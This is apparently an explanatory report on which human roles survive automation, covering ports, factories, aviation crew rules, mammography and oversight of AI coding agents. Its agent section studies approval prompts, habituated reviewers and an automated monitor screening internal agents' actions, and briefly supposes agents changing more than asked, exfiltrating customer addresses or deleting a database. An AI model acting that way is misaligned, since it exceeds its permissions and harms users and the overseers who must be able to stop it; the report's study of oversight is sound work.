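The terminal can't finish loading a ship until people fasten the rods that secure the containers, which could otherwise fall overboard at sea. As with the seal fitter on the pump line, the rest of the work depends on a small share of the labour. Union contracts also affect how many people work on a ship, but people would have to fasten the rods even without those contracts.

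Two 2022 studies reached opposite conclusions about how automation affected jobs at the same two terminals in the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The dockworkers' union funded a report by the Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group, which estimated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. The employers' association funded a report by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which found that paid hours at the two terminals had risen by 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals.

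Both studies can be right, because the union's estimates how much labour the terminals would have used without automation, while the employers' counts the hours people worked. Suppose a terminal handles 50% more containers with 31.5% more hours. Employment there has grown, but each container takes about 12% less labour, and a conventional terminal with the same cargo would have hired more people. A terminal that attracts cargo with its new machines may also take work from dockworkers elsewhere.

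More neutral reviews describe less dramatic effects. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation, with mixed effects on their workforces. The first finding is consistent with the loss of driving jobs, since automation can save labour without speeding up the port, but it means that owners cannot count on extra cargo to create new jobs.

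### Where the jobs went

Factories offer better evidence on total employment. *Robots and Firms* (2021), a peer-reviewed study by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers over 27 years. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people than they otherwise would have. Labour per unit of output therefore fell by roughly 8% to 12%. Firms that didn't adopt robots lost jobs, probably in part because they lost customers to firms that did.

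In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, which let them capture both job gains and losses within each region. They estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points. Visitors to a growing, automated factory can miss this effect, because the lost jobs may be in a competitor's factory.

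The cases in this table differ in how much of the old work survived, but the remaining jobs are similar.

| Site | What the machines do | What people still do there | What happened to the old work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffler's factory | Carry baskets of parts | Supervise, set up tasks, deal with faults | The one reported worker became a supervisor |
| Amazon's warehouses | Carry shelves, sort parcels, pick some items | Pick, pack, retrieve fallen items, repair | Fewer people per item; more technicians |
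| Philips' shaver factory | Assemble the product | Supervise the machines | About a tenth as many workers as at the manual plant |
| Rio Tinto's mines | Drive trucks and trains | Load trucks, maintain roads, clear obstacles, repair | Driving vanished; a smaller control-room job replaced it |
| Container terminals | Move and stack containers | Secure containers, plug in refrigerated ones, repair | Much driving vanished; some crane operators moved to desks |

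People still do maintenance and handle exceptions in all four settings. They also do the work between one machine's job and the next, such as putting an item into a box or fastening a container to a ship. Control rooms matter most in mines and ports, where the machines are large, spread out and expensive to leave idle.

These jobs will grow or shrink for different reasons. Maintenance increases with the number of machines and the hours they run. Packing and lashing increase with the volume of goods, so a port that loads twice as many containers needs roughly twice as much lashing. Control-room work depends mainly on how often something unusual happens.

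If everyone left, the sites would also keep running for very different lengths of time. An Amazon warehouse would stop sending out most orders almost at once. At a mine, the trucks would soon be queuing beside diggers that had no one to operate them. An automated terminal could keep rearranging containers in its yard but could not send a fully loaded ship safely to sea. Going by the 2003 account, only Fanuc's factory would still be producing anything a few weeks later.

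## What do people still do when AI agents carry out software and office work?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example to run code, edit files or send messages. Programmers were the first to use agents widely. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering makes up almost half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface, which other companies use to build their own products. No other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Anthropic reported in a later study that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

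### Where a person can step in

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers pay twice for delivery. The agent reads the code, runs a few commands to find the fault, rewrites some lines and tests them.

An agent may ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command. This keeps the programmer, who can block the command before it takes effect, in the loop. But the programmer sees only one step, and a step that looks harmless may be part of a bad plan.

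If the agent doesn't have to ask permission, the programmer can be on the loop rather than in it, watching the agent work and interrupting when necessary. Interrupting can stop the agent from spending an hour rebuilding the payment system when the fault is in a table of delivery prices, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a reviewer must accept before they become part of the shared code. The reviewer can reject the request or change any line, but can't undo what the agent did while working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

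Someone can also audit the work later by reading a log of the agent's actions. If they find that the agent sent customers' addresses to an outside service, it is too late to undo that, but the shop can still cut off the agent's access and warn the customers.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected the changed lines. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

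In the same survey, the most common reasons programmers gave for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Much of the work of supervising an agent is therefore explaining again, more precisely, what one wanted.

### How approval changes with experience

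Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes its settings. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, and many people eventually stop answering them. Anthropic found in its study of agent autonomy that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%.

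More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

Anthropic explains the two trends by suggesting that beginners check every step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but averages can't show whether the people who switch off approvals are the same people who keep watching. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some may have switched off approvals because they disliked the requests from the start.

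Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, in 12% it needs a password or other access, and in 11% it requests approval. These questions put a person back in the loop, but only when the software detects a reason to ask, as with Waymo's requests for help.

Human involvement seems to fall as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's public interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

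Independent data are more mixed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to let a tool record their work on public projects. These users interrupted only 4.5% of turns midway, but in 45.7% they objected after the agent had stopped, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed.

Users also kept only 59% of the code the agents wrote. But in 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the saved code, and the share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Either the agent wrote better code when working alone, or people checked it less closely. Better code can't fully explain the difference, because the code from these sessions introduced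 about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code did.

People who review agents' pull requests also approve more of them over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the remaining reviews contained only comments. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months.

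The reviewers may have been right to become less strict, because developers updated the agents during the study and the code may have improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. They still suspect that habit played a part, since comments per review fell by 22% and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

Programmers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily take the same care when approving actions. In Wu's survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other programmers, a difference small enough to be chance. Programmers who gave their agents more freedom also didn't make up for it with more safeguards. These findings count against the more reassuring version of Anthropic's interpretation,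 although the survey relies on self-reports.

Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its own data support requiring approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Approval in advance is the surest way for a person to prevent harm from these actions, and Anthropic estimates that they make up only 0.8% of agents' actions.

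### Building the next Claude

Anthropic uses Claude to build Claude. In a securities filing in October 2026, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That is far below 45 times as fast, and the figures' different starting dates can't explain such a large gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a better explanation on its blog in 2025: AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Anthropic counts setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing a model's training as engineering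 too.

The estimate of the company's pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the closest thing to an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement.

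Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models on a scale from the research group Epoch AI.

According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it. The quarter led by Claude and the 90% done with people add up to more than 100%, so some of the work must count as both. "Led" seems to mean that Claude directs work under human supervision. The figure does not show that a quarter of the research would continue without the researchers.

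People still choose which problems to work on. Anthropic says Claude has not yet shown the "research taste" to pick the ones that matter most, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. But Claude is getting better at smaller decisions. An internal Anthropic test compared Claude's choice of next step in real research sessions with the researcher's. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The test favoured Claude because it only used moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The improvement is more informative, since the earlier and later models had the same advantage.

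Engineers also review Claude's code. In mid-2026 Anthropic considered this code about as good as code written by people, and expected it to be better within the year. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck. If each engineer contributes 45 times as much code, colleagues who read every line have 45 times as much to read. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In Wu's survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

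One response is to let software approve some actions. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes the final decision on borderline actions to a second agent. A programmer who turns it on no longer approves these actions but still chooses which agent does.

Testing is also moving to agents. In Wu's survey, 53% of programmers gave agents a lot of freedom in testing, the highest figure for any activity, while 34% did so in planning, the lowest. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that its own staff have handed over writing code faster than deciding what to build.

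Anthropic runs too many AI agents for people to approve each action. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A screening system checks every action before it goes ahead. That month, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

Reviewing a billion decisions at five seconds each would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's full-time work for some 8,700 people. At that volume, software has to do the screening. It blocks roughly 21,000 actions a month, or about 700 a day, which a small team could review. But the team would learn nothing about harmful actions the software had allowed unless it also checked a sample of the allowed actions.

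### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later, went further than most in using AI for customer service. Its assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. People handled the other third, more than a million chats. Klarna also laid off workers and paused hiring, Customer Experience Dive reports.

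In February 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do every job that people do. By May, he was saying that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). The company began recruiting people for customer service again.

The reversal was smaller than it sounded. Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. The new recruits were freelancers working remotely in what the company called an "Uber-type" arrangement, and it planned for them eventually to replace agents at its outsourcing contractors, according to McKay's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Klarna also kept using the AI assistant, which it said was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents by early 2026.

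According to Sacra, people at Klarna now handle complex or unusual problems, moments when a customer is especially valuable to the company, and requests from premium members. Unusual problems go to a person because the assistant handles them badly, so a better assistant could take them back. Premium members get a person because Klarna expects them to value one. Siemiatkowski has compared human contact to a "VIP" service and promised customers "a human connection", ITPro reports. People might still do this work if the assistant improved, unless Klarna stopped selling human contact as a perk.

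Klarna's public explanations mix the two reasons. The company complained about quality, which suggests that its first job cuts went beyond what the assistant could do. But it also talked about empathy and its brand, so it seems some of the jobs would have come back even if the assistant had answered every question correctly.

### Removing a person by changing a setting

Klarna can move conversations from people to software, or back again, without building anything. A Claude Code user can switch off every approval in the settings and switch them all back on the next morning. Moving physical work from people to machines usually requires new equipment. Paris had to fit platform doors before it could take the drivers off metro line 4, and Philips had to install robot arms to do its assembly workers' jobs.

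Office jobs may disappear with less warning than factory jobs. A factory owner has to buy and install improved robots and train people to maintain them, while a company may already be paying for a language model when it gets better at an office task. Anthropic believes that its models can already handle more freedom than users give them. If so, people could step back from a lot of work without further technical progress, as they get used to giving the models more freedom.

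Such a change is also hard to see from outside, because a changed setting, unlike a new machine, may not appear in a company's accounts or on its factory floor. Two programmers doing the same job may also supervise their agents quite differently. In Wu's survey, differences between programmers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2%. A public tracker that listed software testing as "human in the loop" would therefore be wrong about some programmers.

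The removal test can mislead here as well. Output is a good measure of whether the work needs someone to give instructions or fix mistakes, but not of whether it needs someone to refuse an agent's requests. An agent would usually work faster without having to ask for approval, so by that measure the person who answers its requests reduces output, even though that person may be the only one in a position to stop it from deleting a customer database.

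Changing the setting back does not always bring people back into the work. Klarna could find freelancers to answer its customers. Anthropic could spend an afternoon making its agents ask for permission again, but it would not have 8,700 people ready to answer their requests.

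## Where do people stay because a rule requires them?

An airline can't replace a pilot with software, however well the aircraft flies itself, because the law sets a minimum crew. China likewise requires one safety officer for every three robotaxis. Other positions survive because of a union contract or a professional guideline. Klarna had no such rule to follow and could replace its customer-service staff as soon as it thought its software was good enough. People often disagree about whether a required position is still needed, and the most vocal tend to have money or jobs at stake.

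### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). US airlines must also have at least two. The autopilot does most of the flying in cruise, so a removal test on an ordinary day would show little loss from removing one pilot. The second pilot matters most when something goes wrong. Each pilot checks the other's work, and either can take over if the other collapses.

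One pilot may already be alone at the controls while a tired colleague takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control again. Manufacturers want to go further with what they call extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours in cruise while the other slept. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crews can take turns resting, and the proposal aims to reduce the number of extra pilots needed.

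Airbus and Dassault have argued that having only one pilot at the controls during cruise would ease pilot shortages and let crews rest better on long flights, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Pilots flying alone would have to meet higher standards of experience and health.

### What the European study tested

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. Dutch and German aerospace researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then considered how events such as a fuel leak, an engine failure or a bomb threat would unfold with only one pilot flying.

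*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator. One pilot left the simulator at the start of each flight. The other then had to deal with a passenger who was getting sicker or, on a separate flight, with the failure of two hydraulic systems. The absent pilot returned about two minutes after the lone pilot pressed a call button. To imitate the grogginess of someone who has just woken up, the returning pilot was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

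In the hydraulic failure, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload close to the limit, while another rated it near zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. During the medical emergency, one pilot chose to divert to a closed airport and realised the mistake only when explaining the plan to the returning colleague. In six of the nine hydraulic failures, the returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule by helping early, and several pilots said that sitting and watching would be unrealistic in a real emergency.

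Every flight began with one pilot alone, so the experiment doesn't show how often a pair would have made the same mistakes. Niedermeier and Buch note that nine crews are too few for statistics, so they use the results only to identify hazards. The pilots also said the A350 had made their work easy, and that the same failure would have been much harder to handle in a less automated Airbus.

The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, dealt mainly with fatigue. Zon and Roelen report that 80% of the crews described high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned from resting. But the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, which made the test easier.

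A second pilot's ability to notice that the first is ill or asleep is hard to replace. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could recognise as many kinds of trouble as a person in the next seat. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Healthy pilots also need the toilet about every two hours, and they might have to spend longer than that alone.

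Zon and Roelen conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as flying with two pilots. This is weaker than saying it would be more dangerous. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the study could not estimate how well those systems would work. The finding is still enough to keep the second pilot, because anyone who wants to relax the rule has to show that doing so is safe.

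EASA has left the question open. In its summary, the agency limits the finding to current cockpits and describes a future "smart cockpit" that would reduce the pilot's workload and monitor alertness. Airlines would first have to use this technology with two pilots and show that it improved safety. EASA has moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News (*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

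### Who defends the second pilot

Pilots' unions have campaigned hardest for the rule. In August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) set out their case to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. In their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, they argue that two pilots sitting side by side can read each other's body language, and that junior pilots learn from senior ones throughout a flight. They also say the proposal's real purpose is to save money.

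The savings may be smaller than either side expects. Zon and Roelen found that airlines would have to pay for new systems and training. Airlines would gain financially only if regulators also let crews work longer, and the researchers saw no sign of that.

ALPA, the main US airline pilots' union, credits "sustained advocacy" with stalling a plan to fly the A350 with a reduced crew by 2026 (*RCO Update*, 2025). Forty-five senators from both parties have also opposed single-pilot airline flights, according to FLYING's *Senators Urge Transportation Secretary to Oppose Single-Pilot Flights*. In December 2026 the transport workers' federation joined the campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and ground staff (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). Pilots have jobs to protect and Airbus has aircraft to sell, but the EASA study supports the pilots on the main safety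 question.

The rule does not guarantee that two pilots, or even one, will be awake. In a European Cockpit Association survey, nearly 77% of respondents said they had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks (Walsh, 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*). The figure comes from a pilots' organisation, and tired pilots may have been more likely to reply. The finding strengthens the case for keeping a second pilot in the cockpit, but also the manufacturers' case for giving pilots more time in a proper bed.

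### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines favour having two radiologists read each screening mammogram, because one may spot a cancer the other misses. This takes a lot of time, and radiologists are in short supply. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether software could do some of the second reader's work.

Half the women had their mammograms read twice, as usual. For the other half, software sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two, depending on the estimated risk, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but they still read every mammogram and decided which women to call back for more tests.

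*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were "interval cancers", diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Earlier results showed that the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

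The benefit looks smaller when measured by interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. That difference could be due to chance. The detection rates work out to roughly 340 cancers found by radiologists with AI and 260 without, so the improvement came more from finding extra cancers than from missing fewer. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

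The trial is good evidence that software can do much of the second radiologist's job, but it didn't test removing the first, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The 80.5% result came from people and software working together. Software working alone might have missed more cancers, frightened thousands of healthy women by calling them back, or done just as well. To find out, researchers would need a group of women for whom radiologists read only the mammograms that the software flagged for review. They would also need to know how often the remaining radiologist corrects the software, a question researchers have started to answer with experiments on human overseers.

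The pressure to relax double reading comes partly from the shortage of radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the researchers' view that their findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are scarce. Once a programme relies on one reader for most women, the same shortage will give people a reason to ask whether it needs that remaining reader, and it would be a mistake to use this trial to answer that question.

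### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have protected their jobs by contract. USMX's *Master Contract*, an agreement between the port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), runs until 30 September 2030. Fortune (2025) reports that the union won it and a 62% pay rise over six years after a three-day strike in 2024.

The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Cranes in the storage yard can be operated remotely, but each new one must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, so one person can't look after several of them during those hours.

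A port employer that wants to introduce new technology must tell the dockworkers' union before buying it and negotiate how many people will work with it. If local talks don't produce an agreement within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator. The union can demand an audit later. A terminal that breaks the terms must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, dockworkers can refuse to work.

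Clerks have even stronger protection, because employers may not use automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work at all. A clerk must also check by eye, in real time, that every truck movement through the gate matches the appointment system.

An appendix argues for human crane operators on the grounds that, with cameras, alignment guides and controls that stop the load swinging, they can stack containers with two-inch gaps, a precision "comparable to automation". This may show that employers lose little accuracy by keeping operators, but it doesn't show that the cranes need them. The contract's main purpose is to protect employment, as Article XI states.

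At the top rate of $54 an hour, an operator who works 40 hours a week earns about $112,000 a year before overtime and benefits. Port employers complain that US ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The International Transport Forum found that automated ports are generally no more productive than others, which weakens that complaint, but employers still have to pay the operators' wages.

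The union also had to compromise. It had vowed to accept no automation or semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, and Donald Trump backed it as president-elect with a statement against port automation. But the contract lets semi-automation spread. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers agreed to add one job for each such crane, which is still less labour than conventional cranes would need. In New Jersey, the people in these new jobs will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. Employers can therefore comply fully with a rule about the number of jobs while moving people away from the controls.

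### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it helps make certain important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a decision, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

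These requirements match the conditions for effective oversight fairly well, but leave a lot to the developer and the user. The measures only have to be proportionate to the risk and the setting. The text sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. It also doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. A bank could appoint one well-trained employee to oversee ten thousand loan decisions a day, and regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was effective.

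Article 14 is much more specific about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

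None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause.

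### Human judgment over weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of failures that lead to unintended attacks.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that may attack any tank in a certain valley for the next two hours. The commander has used judgment in choosing the valley, the type of target and the time limit, even if nobody looks at each tank before the weapon fires. Whether this level of judgment is "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and the directive does not define the word.

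Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces use them. The rules exempt some systems, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The pressure to loosen human control comes largely from the speed of combat. The head of North American air defence gave senators that reason for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

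Some researchers want stricter limits, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. They also explain why a treaty would be hard to enforce. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. An inspector could see that a weapon had a control screen, but not how carefully its operator would think before using the weapon.

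### When a rule protects a check

Companies have an incentive to drop a safeguard that rarely makes a difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second pilot costs an airline $1,000 a flight and that flying without one would cause one extra crash in every million flights. The airline would save $1 billion for each extra crash. If it expected insurance to cover most of its losses, it might decide the second pilot was not worth the money, though its passengers would probably disagree. Competition strengthens this incentive, since an airline that kept its second pilots would have to charge more than one that didn't. A rule requiring second pilots removes that disadvantage by applying to both airlines.

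The same protection can do harm when the machine has become the better check. Judging by the Swedish results, a screening programme that required two radiologists to read every mammogram would use far more of their time and probably find fewer cancers. A less serious example is the clerk at the port gate. A camera could compare most trucks with their appointments, and the clerk may catch almost nothing that the camera would miss. If so, paying the clerk may still be a reasonable way to share the gains from new machines with dockworkers, though it should not count as a safety measure.

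Employers can often tell whether a person is still needed, or stays only because a rule requires it, by recording how often the person catches mistakes the machine would have let through and how much harm those mistakes would have done. Airlines and hospitals could collect these figures before asking to remove anyone. They would need a lot of data to judge rare disasters. A year without a catch would prove little about whether a second pilot is needed, but it would be much stronger evidence about a clerk who checks hundreds of trucks a day.

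### What makes a rule last

A rule is more likely to last if several parties must agree to change it and if outsiders can easily tell when someone breaks it.

| Rule | Who can relax it | How an outsider could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | Aviation regulators, in practice with international agreement | Count the people in the cockpit |
| Two radiologists | Health authorities and screening programmes | Look at who signed each reading |
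| Dockworkers' contract | The union and employers together | Visit the terminal; audit its technology |
| Article 14 | EU lawmakers | Test the stop button; judging the overseer is harder |
| US weapons directive | The Department of Defense | Very difficult, since much of the evidence is secret |

The two-pilot rule is strong on both counts. Even if EASA approved single-pilot cruising, airlines, unions and ICAO would also have to accept it, according to AVweb. Regulators sometimes tighten such rules. On 29 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several models of Cessna Citation business jet certified for two pilots (Htin 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The weapons directive is weak on both counts because the department that has to follow it can also rewrite it.

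Rules that require people also depend on organised support. Dockworkers can close ports and pilots can ground airlines, but people wrongly refused loans by an AI system don't know each other and can't strike. This may help explain why Article 14 was so easy to postpone.

But support has not always been enough to save a job when evidence suggested it was unnecessary. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and pilots' unions fought for years to keep the three-person crew. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of jets safely, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Airliners still carry a second pilot because nobody has produced similar evidence that one pilot can fly safely alone. EASA's decision is due in 2030, the same year the dockworkers' contract runs out.

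## Can the people who remain notice a failure and stop it?

A rule requiring a second pilot in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that the pilot will notice a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may get worse at catching a machine's failures as the machine gets better.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer didn't know how to automate, which is often the hardest part of the job. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

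Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become inexperienced again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

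Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit in 1987 who relied on an automatic alarm to tell them if the wing flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. The alarm failed, the crew didn't check the flaps themselves, and the crash killed everyone on board but one.

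A machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In Kaber and Endsley's other example, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific kept correcting for a failing engine. The pilot didn't realise anything was wrong until the corrections stopped, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Even an alert operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check that it decides correctly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

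These problems can take a generation to appear. The people who monitored the first automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice at work. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

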